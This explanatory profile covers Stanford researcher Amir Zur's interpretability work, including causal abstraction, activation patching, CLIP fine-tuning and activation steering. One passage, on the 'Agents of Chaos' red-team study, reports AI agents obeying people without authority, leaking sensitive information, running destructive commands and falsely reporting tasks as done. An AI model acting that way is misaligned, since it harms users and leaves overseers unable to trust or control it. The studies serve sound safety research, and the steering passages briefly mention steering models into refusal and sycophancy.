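# Amir Zur: career and research in language model interpretability

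## Who is Amir Zur, and where has he worked?

Amir Zur is a researcher at Stanford University who studies how language models work internally. A language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word is and picking one. Its developers can inspect every number in the network, but they can't tell from the numbers alone why it gives a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to explain why. Zur usually does this by changing something inside a running model and seeing how the output changes. Since 2023 he has used this method to explain models' decisions and to control what they write. He did nearly all of this work with others, and another researcher is the lead author on several of the papers.

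### Stanford, Microsoft and Stanford again

Zur earned a BA in linguistics and an MS in computer science at Stanford. On his homepage, he names Christopher Potts and Atticus Geiger as his research advisers there. Potts leads a research group that spans linguistics and computer science, and Geiger was finishing a doctorate with him at the time. The group's page lists Geiger's PhD and Zur's undergraduate honors thesis under 2023.

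Zur submitted the thesis, *Causal Abstraction for Interpretable, Debiased, and Accessible Language Models*, on 23 May 2023, with Potts as supervisor. He argues in it that explaining a model and making it fair are closely related problems, because researchers who can find where a network holds a concept, such as the gender of the person in a sentence, can also strengthen or weaken that concept's effect on the output. Zur strengthened the concept of a text's purpose in a model that scores how well a text fits an image, so that the score would depend on whether the text replaces the image for readers who cannot see it or only accompanies it. He then tried to weaken the effect of gender in models that judge sentiment or complete sentences, and listed a narrow definition of gender and imprecise measures of bias among the weaknesses of this second attempt.

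On 26 August 2024, Zur started full-time at Microsoft as a data scientist, working on "interactive and explainable agents" (agents here are AI systems that take actions as well as producing text). He also did research at the Pr(Ai)²R Group, where he studied how language models make decisions while they generate text. Geiger, the group's principal investigator, says it works on the theoretical foundations of interpretability to develop better methods for understanding and controlling AI.

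It is unclear exactly when he did this research. Zur's homepage describes it in the past tense and gives Microsoft as his current job, but his publications from mid-2025 list the group, not Microsoft. *Causal Abstraction* (2025), by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, appeared in a journal in May and lists Zur under Pr(Ai)²R. The July poster for *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, by Zur, Bigelow and colleagues, lists only Pr(Ai)²R and Harvard as institutions. He probably continued research with the group while employed at Microsoft, but the papers do not settle this, because an affiliation line can also record where an author did the work.

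By February 2026 Zur was back at Stanford. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) lists him at both Pr(Ai)²R and Stanford, and a second paper from the same month lists him at Stanford alone. His profile on the social network Bluesky lists a PhD in Stanford's natural language processing group. A site that compiles researchers' profiles lists him in 2026 as a first-year student with Potts as adviser. A copy of his homepage from November 2025 still has him at Microsoft, but its newest news item dates from September 2024, so the page was most likely out of date. Zur is probably now a PhD student at Stanford. It is plausible that Potts advises him, given their history, but only the profile site lists Potts as his adviser, and none of these sources dates the start of the PhD.

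### Collaborators

Geiger is Zur's most consistent co-author. He advised the student research, worked with Zur on the theory of causal explanation, and then worked with him on two studies of steering. Steering means changing a model's internal numbers while it writes to push the output towards a chosen behaviour or answer. By February 2026, Geiger was affiliated with Pr(Ai)²R and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

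The work on causal explanation came largely from Potts and his collaborators. Zhengxuan Wu, who wrote a master's thesis and a doctorate with Potts, led a 2023 paper on explaining a model's predictions through concepts, with Zur, Geiger and Potts among the co-authors. Elisa Kreiss, another of Potts's doctoral students, studies image descriptions. Zur's thesis draws on her findings, and she was second author on *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024), in which he returned to the subject.

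Zur worked on the steering studies with people outside Stanford. Aruna Sankaranarayanan, of MIT and Pr(Ai)²R, led the study of which parts of a model to change. Eric Bigelow and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, both then at Harvard, worked with Zur and Geiger on the study of whether a model's internal state reflects the different answers it could still reach. Early versions of both appeared in the same poster session on 19 July 2025, at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues presented *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, and Zur, Bigelow and colleagues presented the study of possible answers.

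Zur wrote a post on subliminal learning with David Bau, who runs a lab at Northeastern University, and members of that lab. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. Zur also co-wrote a much larger paper about AI agents with them.

### Two projects outside his main line

In 2023 Zur led an education research project with co-authors from Stanford's departments of biology, chemistry and biomedical computation and its school of education. An instructor who labels each exam question with the skill it tests can tell students what they have yet to master, but the labelling takes so much time that many instructors skip it. In *Meta-Learning for Better Learning*, Zur, Applebaum and colleagues tried to automate the labelling. They collected 4,875 questions and 1,267 learning objectives from physics and chemistry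 textbooks and from one Stanford chemistry course. The team wrote 75 objectives for the Stanford course and found that the 98 exam questions tested only 53 of them.

Every course has its own objectives, so a classifier limited to a fixed list of labels is of little use in the next course. The team therefore gave the classifier a few questions that test an objective and an equal number that do not. The classifier turns each question into a list of numbers, averages the lists within each group, and assigns a new question to the group whose average is closer to the new question's list. One version took its lists from the last hidden layer of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, without further training.

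These classifiers reached an AUC of 0.84 both on held-out combinations of questions and objectives and on a course whose questions and objectives were all new to them, so the approach carries over to a new course. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen matching question above a randomly chosen non-matching one, and guessing gives 0.5. At 0.84, the classifiers get the order wrong for roughly one such pair in six, so an instructor would still want to check the labels.

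The other project, the large paper with Bau's lab, is *Agents of Chaos*. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents their own email accounts, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on a virtual machine. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to break them. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information or ran destructive commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when it had not.

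Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one clear case, and they don't estimate how often they occur. Their set-up was also looser than the makers of the agent software recommend, because the software is not meant for several users at once. Zur is one of 38 authors, and there were twenty testers, so he may not have tested the agents himself. The general account of the method describes the testers as a group, and there is no basis for crediting him with any particular finding.

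### What an intervention can show

Understanding Zur's main line of work requires some background on how language models work internally. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or number that the model handles as one unit. As the model processes the tokens, each part of the network computes an activation, a list of numbers, and passes it on. The final activations determine the probabilities for the next token. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The sky is maybe red?", for example, a head could bring information about "maybe" to the end of the sentence, where the model begins its answer.

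Researchers can alter such a model through fine-tuning or an intervention. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. It changes the network's stored settings, which affects every later run. In an intervention, researchers deliberately change an input or an activation to see what effect this has. An intervention on an activation does not change the stored settings and lasts only as long as the researcher keeps applying it.

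Zur explains the use of interventions in his thesis with an imaginary fact-checker, a language model that outputs 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. Suppose a researcher suspects that a confident tone also fools it. Let A stand for "the sentence is true", B for "the sentence sounds confident" and Y for "the model outputs 1". The suspicion is then a small algorithm:

Y = A or B

"The sky is maybe red?" is false and hesitant, so A and B both fail and the output should be 0. If the researcher could switch B on without changing the sentence, then under the algorithm, the output should become 1.

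A real network has no switch labeled B, so the researcher has to take the value from another run. The researcher first runs the model on "The sky is surely red!" and saves the activation at the place that might hold the sentence's confidence. Then the researcher runs the model on "The sky is maybe red?", replaces the activation at that place with the saved one partway through, and lets the computation finish. This is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention. If the output flips from 0 to 1, and the two sentences differ only in confidence, then something at that place carries confidence through to the answer. Patching one attention head at a time can show where in the model tone matters, while rewording the sentence would show only that it matters somewhere.

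A correlation cannot show that a model uses a piece of information. The common correlational tool is the linear probe, a linear model that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. A probe might tell confident sentences from hesitant ones almost perfectly, but the difference might still have no effect on the fact-checker's output. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge tracks the fuel very well, but pushing the needle up by hand won't take the car any further. Zur points out in the thesis that networks hold a great deal of information that may never affect their output.

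Later experiments support his view. *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards correct reasoning, tested steering on the attention heads from which a probe could best read whether an answer was correct. This brought little or no improvement, and sometimes did harm. Some heads that a probe can read easily have no effect on the output, and others push it in the wrong direction.

Geiger is more sceptical in a talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, where he doubts that probes and visualisations will identify a model's mechanisms at all. Probes can still establish that information is present, and Zur uses them alongside interventions in the study of possible answers.

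Interventions can also mislead, mostly by missing a real cause. For example, "The sky is maybe blue?" is true but hesitant. A already holds, so the fact-checker outputs 1, and patching in confidence changes nothing, even though confidence is a cause in this model by construction. A researcher therefore has to pick sentences for which the hypothesis predicts a change, because a null result on other sentences proves very little.

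## How did he use causal methods to explain AI models?

To test a hypothesis by patching, a researcher needs two inputs that differ in the right way. Such pairs are easy to invent for an imaginary fact-checker but rare in real text. Zur's earliest interpretability paper deals with this problem.

### Explaining a model through a proxy

Suppose a language model reads restaurant reviews and predicts their star ratings. To find out how much the food affected one prediction, a researcher would need the review the same diner would have written if the food had been worse and everything else had stayed the same. That review does not exist, because the diner had only one meal. Medical researchers face the same problem, since no patient can both take a drug and not take it.

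Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used two substitutes for the missing review in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022, published at ICML 2023). One was an edited version, in which a paid worker changed the review to say the food was bad and tried to leave everything else alone. The other was a different real review with the same labels for everything except the food.

Researchers can collect these substitutes for training, but they won't have one for each new review they want to explain. The team therefore trained a second model, the causal proxy model, to predict how the original would respond. The proxy starts as a copy of the original. It learns to match the original's output on ordinary reviews and, when the researchers signal that the food has changed, to match what the original produces on the substitute review.

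The team tried two ways to signal the change. The simpler one adds a special token to the review, with a different token for each possible change. In the other, called patching, the proxy reads the actual review, and the researchers replace a small slice of its activations with the values from another review in which the food is bad. The proxy gets no other information about the change, so training pushes it to keep its information about food in that slice.

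Wu and colleagues tested the proxies on CEBaB, a benchmark of 2,299 restaurant reviews that human editors expanded to 15,089 texts by changing the food, service, ambiance or noise. Each explanation method predicts how much an edit will change the original model's output, and its error is the distance between the predicted and actual change. For Google's language model BERT, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74. Both kinds of proxy reached 0.45 after training on human edits, and the token version reached 0.63 with the cheaper sampled reviews. Giving the human edits to an older method as extra training data reduced its error only from 0.74 to 0.73, so the gain came mostly from the new training goals rather than the additional text.

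A simpler method did almost as well as the patching proxy. The team asked GPT-3 to write the edited review and then ran the original model on it. For one older type of network, this method's error was lower than the proxy's when human edits served as examples (0.49 against 0.54) but higher with sampled reviews (0.76 against 0.64). Current language models would probably write much better edits than GPT-3 did, so the proxy may no longer have an advantage.

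A proxy also predicts only the original model's outputs. Two models can compute the same outputs differently, so finding a "food" slice in the proxy does not show that the original has one. Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by using the proxy in place of the original. The patching proxy for BERT predicted ratings almost as well as the original, scoring 0.69 against 0.70. But Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no state-of-the-art model yet had an architecture or training objective designed around interpretability.

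### Teaching CLIP what a text is for

Zur then led a project that applied the same kind of training to OpenAI's CLIP model. It addressed a problem from his thesis, how to make an image-text score depend on the text's purpose. People who are blind or have low vision often rely on written descriptions of online images. An automatic score could help developers improve these descriptions, but only if it can distinguish them from captions. For one photograph of Jimi Hendrix, the description mentions that the picture is black and white and that he is playing an electric guitar. The caption gives his name, the venue and the date, which tell a reader who can't see the photograph almost nothing about how it looks.

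In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024), Zur, Kreiss and colleagues found that CLIP scored the description above the caption for only 49.4% of images, no better than chance. They fine-tuned it on Concadia, a dataset of 96,918 images that each have both kinds of text, and compared two training objectives. The simple objective trains CLIP to score the description above the caption.

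The causal objective uses patching. CLIP scores an image with its caption, then scores the same pair again, this time with part of one activation replaced by the value it takes on the description. Training raises the second score above the first. It also lowers a description's score when the patched part comes from a caption. The researchers also used training, not hand selection, to find which combinations of numbers in the activation to replace. They aimed to gather whatever separates descriptions from captions in one known part of the activation.

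Both objectives worked. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's original settings and trains a small set of extra ones, the simple objective led CLIP to prefer the description for about 90% of images, and the causal one for about 86%. Ordinary fine-tuning damaged CLIP's other abilities far more than LoRA did. On a test with 100 categories of image, ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's score from 61.5% to 30.9% with the simple objective and 42.8% with the causal one, while LoRA lowered it only to 55.6% and 53.7%. Averaged over three such tests, the LoRA models kept about 80% of CLIP's original score with the simple objective and 82% with the causal one, so neither objective was clearly better overall.

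The team also compared the scores with the judgments of 16 blind and low-vision people, who had rated 68 image descriptions for an earlier study by Kreiss. The correlation between CLIP's scores and their overall ratings was 0.08 before fine-tuning. With LoRA it rose to 0.29 for the simple objective and 0.20 for the causal one, though even 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ratings. The paper also gives two different figures, 0.29 and 0.38, for the correlation between the simple LoRA model's scores and ratings of how easily people could picture the image. The data support fine-tuning CLIP in this way, but they are too limited to show which objective matches people's judgments better.

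The causal objective has a clearer advantage when researchers want to inspect the result. Zur and colleagues measured how much each word raised or lowered the score, and separated the effect through the patched part from the effect around it. The name "Jimi Hendrix" raised the overall score because it fits the photograph, but its effect through the patched part was negative because names are more typical of captions. Words for concrete things should have a positive effect through that part. In the causally trained model, the correlation between a word's effect and its concreteness was 0.23 through the patched part and 0.10 around it. In the model trained with the simple objective, it was 0.24 for both. The causal objective had therefore concentrated the distinction in the patched part, as the researchers wanted, although they tested only one model and one dataset.

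### When does an algorithm explain a network?

Both projects train a model to represent a concept in a chosen part of its network. Most interpretability researchers instead study existing models, and they need a standard for judging whether a simple explanation of a model is correct. Causal abstraction is one such standard. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match each of the algorithm's variables to a separate part of the network, and intervening on those parts has the effects the algorithm predicts.

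For example, take a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. A researcher suspects that it follows this algorithm:

S = X + Y, then output = S + Z

The researcher thinks that a certain activation holds S. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9. The researcher runs the network on the base input and patches in the activation from the source input. If the hypothesis is right, S is now 9 and Z is still 3, so the output should be 12. Other outputs would point to other explanations:

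| Output after patching | What the patched activation could carry |
|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing that affects the answer |
| 9 | One of the three numbers |
| 12 | The sum of two of the numbers |
| 15 | The sum of all three |

If the network does not output 12, the activation does not play the role of S. The network might still compute X + Y and hold it somewhere else, or add the numbers in another way. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Each number in the source input is 3 higher than in the base input, so an activation that held Y + Z would also give 12. A source input of (2, 4, 7) distinguishes the two cases, because patching X + Y should then give 9 and patching Y + Z should give 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

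The general definition has the same form. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. Let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, and let τ translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention that ω covers,

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

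Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

Geiger and colleagues make three contributions to this theory in their journal paper. They first extend it to concepts that several neurons share. Suppose a network has to hold two values, x₁ and x₂, and its two neurons contain these mixtures:

0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

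Replacing either neuron would disturb both values. A researcher who wants to change only x₁ has to convert the mixtures into x₁ and x₂, change x₁, and convert the values back. The new version of the theory covers this kind of edit as well as the interventions in older versions, which replace a variable's mechanism outright. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the right conversion through training, and the causal objective for CLIP builds on DAS.

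Their second contribution is to give exact definitions of ideas that researchers had used loosely, such as a neuron that takes part in several concepts, or an explanation that is only partly faithful to the network. The third is to show that many existing methods are special cases of causal abstraction, so researchers can compare them in the same terms.

Patching fits the theory most directly, because it makes the same swap in the network and in the algorithm and compares the outputs. Steering fits less neatly, because it can push an activation to a value that no input would produce. In an extreme case, where an activation has the same value for every input, patching it does nothing, but steering it might change the output a great deal. The theory can describe steering if researchers define ω for steering interventions instead of swaps. Geiger and colleagues warn that steering may show how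 to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons.

Zur joined this work after it had begun. The first version, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, January 2023), already contained the accuracy measure and treated several methods as special cases. The later versions have eleven authors, including Zur, and it is unclear which parts are his.

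### Can a correct abstraction still mislead?

The choice of inputs causes a deeper problem than the ambiguous result of 12. Suppose a network receives two numbers, X₁ and X₂, copies X₁ to its output and ignores X₂. If researchers test it only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), an algorithm that copies X₂ to the output will pass every test. It passes even when researchers patch the middle step, because they can match the algorithm's middle variable to the activation that carries X₁. By the formal definition, this algorithm is a valid abstraction on those inputs, but on the input (1, 0) it predicts 0 while the network outputs 1.

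A defender of the theory could restrict the explanation to cases where the two numbers are equal. This would remove the wrong predictions, but the explanation would still be wrong about the cause, because even on (1, 1) the network is copying X₁.

Geiger, Harding and Icard don't discuss this example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), but they respond to a result that raises a similar worry. Sutter and colleagues had proved that, under mild assumptions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if researchers may convert its activations in any way they like. Researchers would then learn very little about a particular network by finding that it implements one of those algorithms.

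They concede part of the point in their response. They think even a contrived match is useful if the goal is only to control a network on a fixed set of inputs, because it identifies what to change. But they agree that causal abstraction alone is not enough to predict what the network will do on new inputs. For that, the match must also reflect how the network itself works, and they suggest that allowing only simple conversions, such as the mixtures above, may help. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which causal variables found under this restriction helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task.

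This answer is reasonable for interpretability in practice, but it doesn't resolve the objection to the definition. High accuracy supports an explanation only for inputs like those researchers tested. In the example, one test on (1, 0) would have exposed the mistake.

### Which methods find the right parts?

Even with an agreed standard, researchers need a way to find the parts of a network that match an algorithm. They have invented many methods for this but have often tested them on different tasks with different measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark to compare them. Zur is one of 23 authors, and the paper credits him and others with writing code and evaluating the baseline methods.

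The benchmark has two tracks. The first tests methods for finding a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task such as arithmetic or answering multiple-choice questions. It keeps the circuit intact and replaces all activations outside it with those from another input. If the circuit is right, the model should behave almost as before. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so a method can't do well just by including most of the model.

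The best method on average was a version of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each connection without patching them one by one. Although it only approximates these effects, it sometimes beat exact patching. On a task about completing sentences with the right name, the circuits it found in Qwen-2.5 had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.49 for exact patching and 0.72 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures the effect of each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of changing many at once.

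The second track compares methods for finding a single variable of an algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, one such variable is the position of the correct answer. If researchers patch in this variable from a question whose answer comes third, the model should choose whichever letter is third in the current question. For this variable in the model Gemma-2, average accuracy across layers was 77% for DAS, 63% for selecting individual neurons, and 51% for selecting features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Across the benchmark, these features were no better than neurons at matching concepts, though researchers had hoped they would be.

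DAS had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only method that used the algorithm to construct its features. The other methods used the algorithm only to choose among features they had already constructed. But Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that powerful methods of this kind can find a match that holds only for the inputs used in the search.

However, DAS did not always find a match. In two-digit addition, the obvious algorithm adds the ones digits and carries a 1 when needed. Suppose the base input is 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and the source input is 30 + 47, which does not. Patching the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. On tests like this, DAS averaged 54% in Llama-3.1 and 31% in Gemma-2, where all the methods were at chance. Either these models don't use a carry when they add, or they represent it in a form that none of the methods could isolate.

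## What did he find about steering a language model?

Patching copies an activation from one particular run, which suits an experiment better than everyday control. To push a model towards a behaviour on any input, researchers usually build a steering vector, and a common kind is the difference-in-means vector. They collect activations from n texts that show the behaviour and n texts that don't, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

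s = (1/n) Σ h(with) − (1/n) Σ h(without)

Each h is the activation at a chosen place in the model. While the model writes, the researchers add s to the activation at that place, often after multiplying it by a number α that sets the strength:

h becomes h + αs

Suppose the average is (3, 1) for texts in verse and (1, 1) for texts in prose. Then s is (2, 0), and adding it raises only the first number, where verse and prose differ.

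Steering sometimes changes a model's answers almost completely and sometimes has no effect. Zur led a study of the points during a model's writing at which steering works, and was second author on a study of where in the model to apply it.

### How one word can settle an answer

A model's answer can depend on a single word it wrote earlier. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model naming the British head of state. The model names Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. By the time it reaches the name, it is almost certain either way, so the final probabilities don't show how uncertain the answer was before it wrote the year.

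Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, recovers this information by resampling. The model first writes one complete answer. The researchers then go back to each token, find the other tokens that the model could plausibly have written there, and let it finish the text many times from each of them. The final answers give the outcome distribution at that token, which is the probability of each possible answer given the text so far:

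oₜ = Σ p(w) × oₜ,w

Here p(w) is the probability that the model writes token w at position t, and oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after it does. Suppose the model writes "profit" next with probability 0.4 and "loss" with probability 0.6. It reaches answer B 90% of the time after "profit" and 5% of the time after "loss". The probability of B is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39. If the model writes "loss", the probability of B drops to 0.05.

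Bigelow and colleagues call a token that causes such a jump a forking token. They found many in GPT-3.5's output, including some punctuation marks and spaces. But high uncertainty about the next token doesn't always mean that the answer is uncertain. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a long piece of mathematical reasoning in which six of the ten points picked for high next-token uncertainty came after the answer was settled, when the model was only choosing between interchangeable wordings.

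### When does steering work?

Zur and colleagues combined this analysis with steering in Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta. In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to give the percentage profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the correct answer is B, a 3% profit. The model works out the cost correctly, but at token 114 it writes that it will calculate the "loss". At that word, the outcome distribution shifts sharply from B to D, a 3% loss, which is the model's final answer.

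The team wanted to know whether steering could still bring the model back to B. They built a difference-in-means vector from 500 generated answers that ended in B and 500 that ended in something else. They tried different token positions and kept the vector that best separated the two groups on other texts, with an accuracy of about 80%. Then they started steering at each token of the original answer in turn, let the model finish ten times, and calculated

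steering success = share of the ten texts that end in B − probability of B without steering

Success was relatively high until token 114, where it fell almost to zero. The other three problems showed a similar pattern. In one, about designing a test for a retrovirus, a sharp change came around the words "good, but", as the model dismissed one of the options. Zur and colleagues concluded on their workshop poster that uncertain models are easier to steer.

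The evidence for this is thin. Steering success and the probability of B had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales across the tokens of the book problem, and the average over all four problems was 0.64. The team also chose problems on which the model was undecided, with its most common answer appearing in four to six of ten trial runs. In addition, the tokens of one text are not independent. After a collapse like the one at "loss", every later token adds another low value for both quantities, so a single event can produce much of the correlation.

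Subtracting the probability of B from steering success lowers the correlation between success and that probability, so the subtraction doesn't produce the positive correlation found. If steering always brought the model to B equally often, success would be lower wherever B was already likely, and the correlation would be negative.

A bigger problem is that the same amount of steering raises a small probability by fewer percentage points. Suppose steering always multiplies the odds of B by five. A 30% chance of B would rise to 68%, but a 1% chance would rise to only about 5%. Steering success would therefore collapse at "loss" even if the model responded to steering exactly as before. Steering early would still be good advice, but the collapse would not show that the model had entered a new, committed state. Measuring the change in the odds instead would help distinguish the two explanations.

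The correlation also concerns the probability of one answer, not uncertainty. A model that is 95% sure of B is not uncertain, and steering can raise the probability of B by at most five points. A direct test would need problems on which the model is confident from the start, which the team left out.

The evidence for the forks themselves is stronger. A jump in the outcome distribution could come from sampling too few texts, so Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Forking Fast*, using two larger models and 100 multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of samples per token, the distribution changed smoothly almost everywhere, and the only sharp changes left were at the forks. Halving the sampling noise takes four times as many samples.

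The team used this pattern to smooth out the noise between forks, which made 30 samples about as informative as 100. At the largest forks, smoothing was slightly worse than using the unsmoothed data. The study confirms that forks exist, but the team did not steer the models, so it did not test whether steering stops working after a fork.

### Can activations predict the answer?

Forking Paths Analysis can take millions of tokens for a single answer. If a model's activations already contain the outcome distribution, a linear probe could predict it with very little computation. Zur and colleagues trained probes to predict the distribution on ten algebra problems, including the one about the book. They also trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2 2B, a Google model, as it processed the text Llama had written. The loss measures how far the predicted distribution is from the real one, and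 a perfect prediction scores 0.

| Basis of the prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |
| Gemma's activations on the same text | 0.19 |
| All probability on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

Both models process the same words, but only Llama is producing the answer. The team therefore takes the gap between 0.11 and 0.19 as a sign that Llama's activations contain information about its future answer that isn't in the text.

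Most of the information is in the text, though. Gemma's activations account for about nine-tenths of the improvement from 0.85 to 0.11. The remaining gap might exist only because Gemma is a smaller, different model that represents the mathematics less well. A better control would be a model clearly stronger than Llama. If its activations still predicted Llama's answers worse than Llama's own did, the case for hidden information would be much stronger.

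The team tested the probes on held-out tokens from the same problems used in training. Neighbouring tokens usually have nearly the same outcome distribution, so a probe can do well on a held-out token because it was trained on the tokens around it. This helps both models' probes, so it casts more doubt on the probes' lead over the simple baselines than on the gap between the two models.

A much larger study by Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, avoided this weakness. It covered four reasoning models and six behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and tested the probes on prompts not used in training. Partway through the reasoning, the probes identified the more likely behaviour with 64% to 91% accuracy. Activations can therefore predict outcomes on new prompts. The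 study compared the probes with random guessing and the average in the data, so it is still unclear how well another model could predict the behaviour from the text.

Their study also suggests another explanation for the collapse at "loss". A probe trained only on final answers, where the behaviour is already in the text, was much worse at predicting behaviour in advance. Kortukov and colleagues argue that difference-in-means vectors usually have the same limitation, because researchers build them from finished responses. Zur's vector for the book problem came from around token 200, where the text probably already contained the answer. It may have represented "the answer B has been given" more than "the answer B is coming". A vector from earlier tokens might have kept working for longer.

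Kortukov and colleagues then controlled the models by having them write several candidates for the next sentence and using a probe to pick the one most likely to lead to the desired behaviour. This method doesn't change any activations. On two of the three models, it produced better text than difference-in-means steering. On the third, it worked for two behaviours that activation steering could not change.

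Zur's account, in which a particular word decides the outcome, applies only when the outcome is still open as the model starts to write. Depending on the model and behaviour, between 12% and 77% of Kortukov and colleagues' prompts led to the same behaviour in all ten trial runs. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes predicted, before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool, with over 90% accuracy. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) takes a more general approach and aims to predict from activations whether a given steering attempt will succeed.

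### Where in the model should researchers steer?

A model of ordinary size has more than a thousand attention heads, and researchers have to decide which to steer. One option is to train a probe on each head and steer the heads whose probes best detect the behaviour. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) instead choose heads by their causal effect. They dropped "Surgical" from the title when they revised the paper in April 2026.

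Their method, Generative Causal Mediation, is meant for behaviours that no single token reveals. Verse, for example, shows in line breaks, rhythm and choice of words throughout an answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model "What is time?" twice, once with an instruction to answer in prose and once in verse, and save both answers.
2. They run the prose prompt again, but patch one attention head with its activation from the verse prompt.
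3. They compute how probable each saved answer now is.
4. They repeat this for every head and every pair of prompts, and rank the heads by their scores.

The score is the head's indirect effect:

IE = log P(verse answer | prose prompt, patched head) − log P(prose answer | prose prompt, patched head)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the score covers the whole answer. A head ranks highly if patching it makes the verse answer more probable relative to the prose answer. The prose answer may well remain more probable, which would make every score negative, but only the order of the heads matters.

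The team tested three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks, with 50 pairs of prompts for each. They tried to make the models write in verse, refuse harmless requests and criticise a haiku the user said they loved. One successfully steered model declined to write a speech promoting peace. Another language model judged the results, and an attempt counted as a success only if the answer showed the behaviour, was fluent and stayed on topic.

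The team compared five ways of choosing heads. Attribution patching is the faster approximation of activation patching, and knockouts set a head's activation to zero instead of patching it. The averages cover every model, task and steering method, and many combinations of strength and number of heads:

| Way of choosing heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 |
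| Linear probes | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | 0.26 |

Patching has a clear advantage on average, but knockouts, which are also a causal method, did no better than chance, so being causal is not enough to make a method better. In the 2025 workshop version, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had reported that all their variants consistently beat the baselines. The probes used activations only at the final token of each answer, while patching used the probability of the whole answer, so some of patching's advantage over probes may come from using more of the text.

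Probes sometimes beat activation patching. The team also tried mean steering, which overwrites a head's activation with the average from the contrasting prompts, and with it probes won in the model SOLAR by 0.61 to 0.46 on criticism and by 0.33 to 0.13 on verse. With difference-in-means steering, patching won on verse by 0.46 to 0.15. Overall, at least one causal variant significantly beat a given baseline in 94% of comparisons with difference-in-means steering, 78% with mean steering and 44% with a trained steering method. The team wrote in the February abstract that their method "consistently outperforms" probes but removed "consistently" in the April revision, which fits these results better.

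The averages include many poor settings. With the best setting for each case, difference-in-means steering of fewer than a tenth of the heads succeeded at least 94% of the time in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. But the team chose these settings using the same 50 prompts it had used to build the vectors. On new prompts from other datasets, the success rate fell to 40–80% for refusal, 20–80% for verse, and 10–30% for sycophancy.

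Sycophancy had looked like the easiest task on the original prompts, where steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time. Those prompts differed only in whether the user loved or hated the haiku, so the vector may have captured the user's opinion of a poem. If so, it would do little to reduce sycophancy towards experts stating their views, which the new test measured.

### Is it necessary to choose heads at all?

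Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also steered every head at once, at low strength. In some models and tasks, this worked as well as steering the selected heads, on both the original and the new prompts. It sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant, but it did little harm to scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The methods that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to lower those scores the most. The team expects selecting heads to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several behaviours at once, but did not test this.

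For control alone, then, it may be simplest to steer everything gently. The ranking is more useful for finding which parts of a model matter. Another paper supports its basic idea, at least in one test, that a small number of heads can account for most of an effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) ranked the 672 heads of Gemma-2-9B by their individual causal effect on sycophancy. Patching the top ten lowered the rate of sycophancy from 100% to 23%, and patching the next ten lowered it only to 13%.

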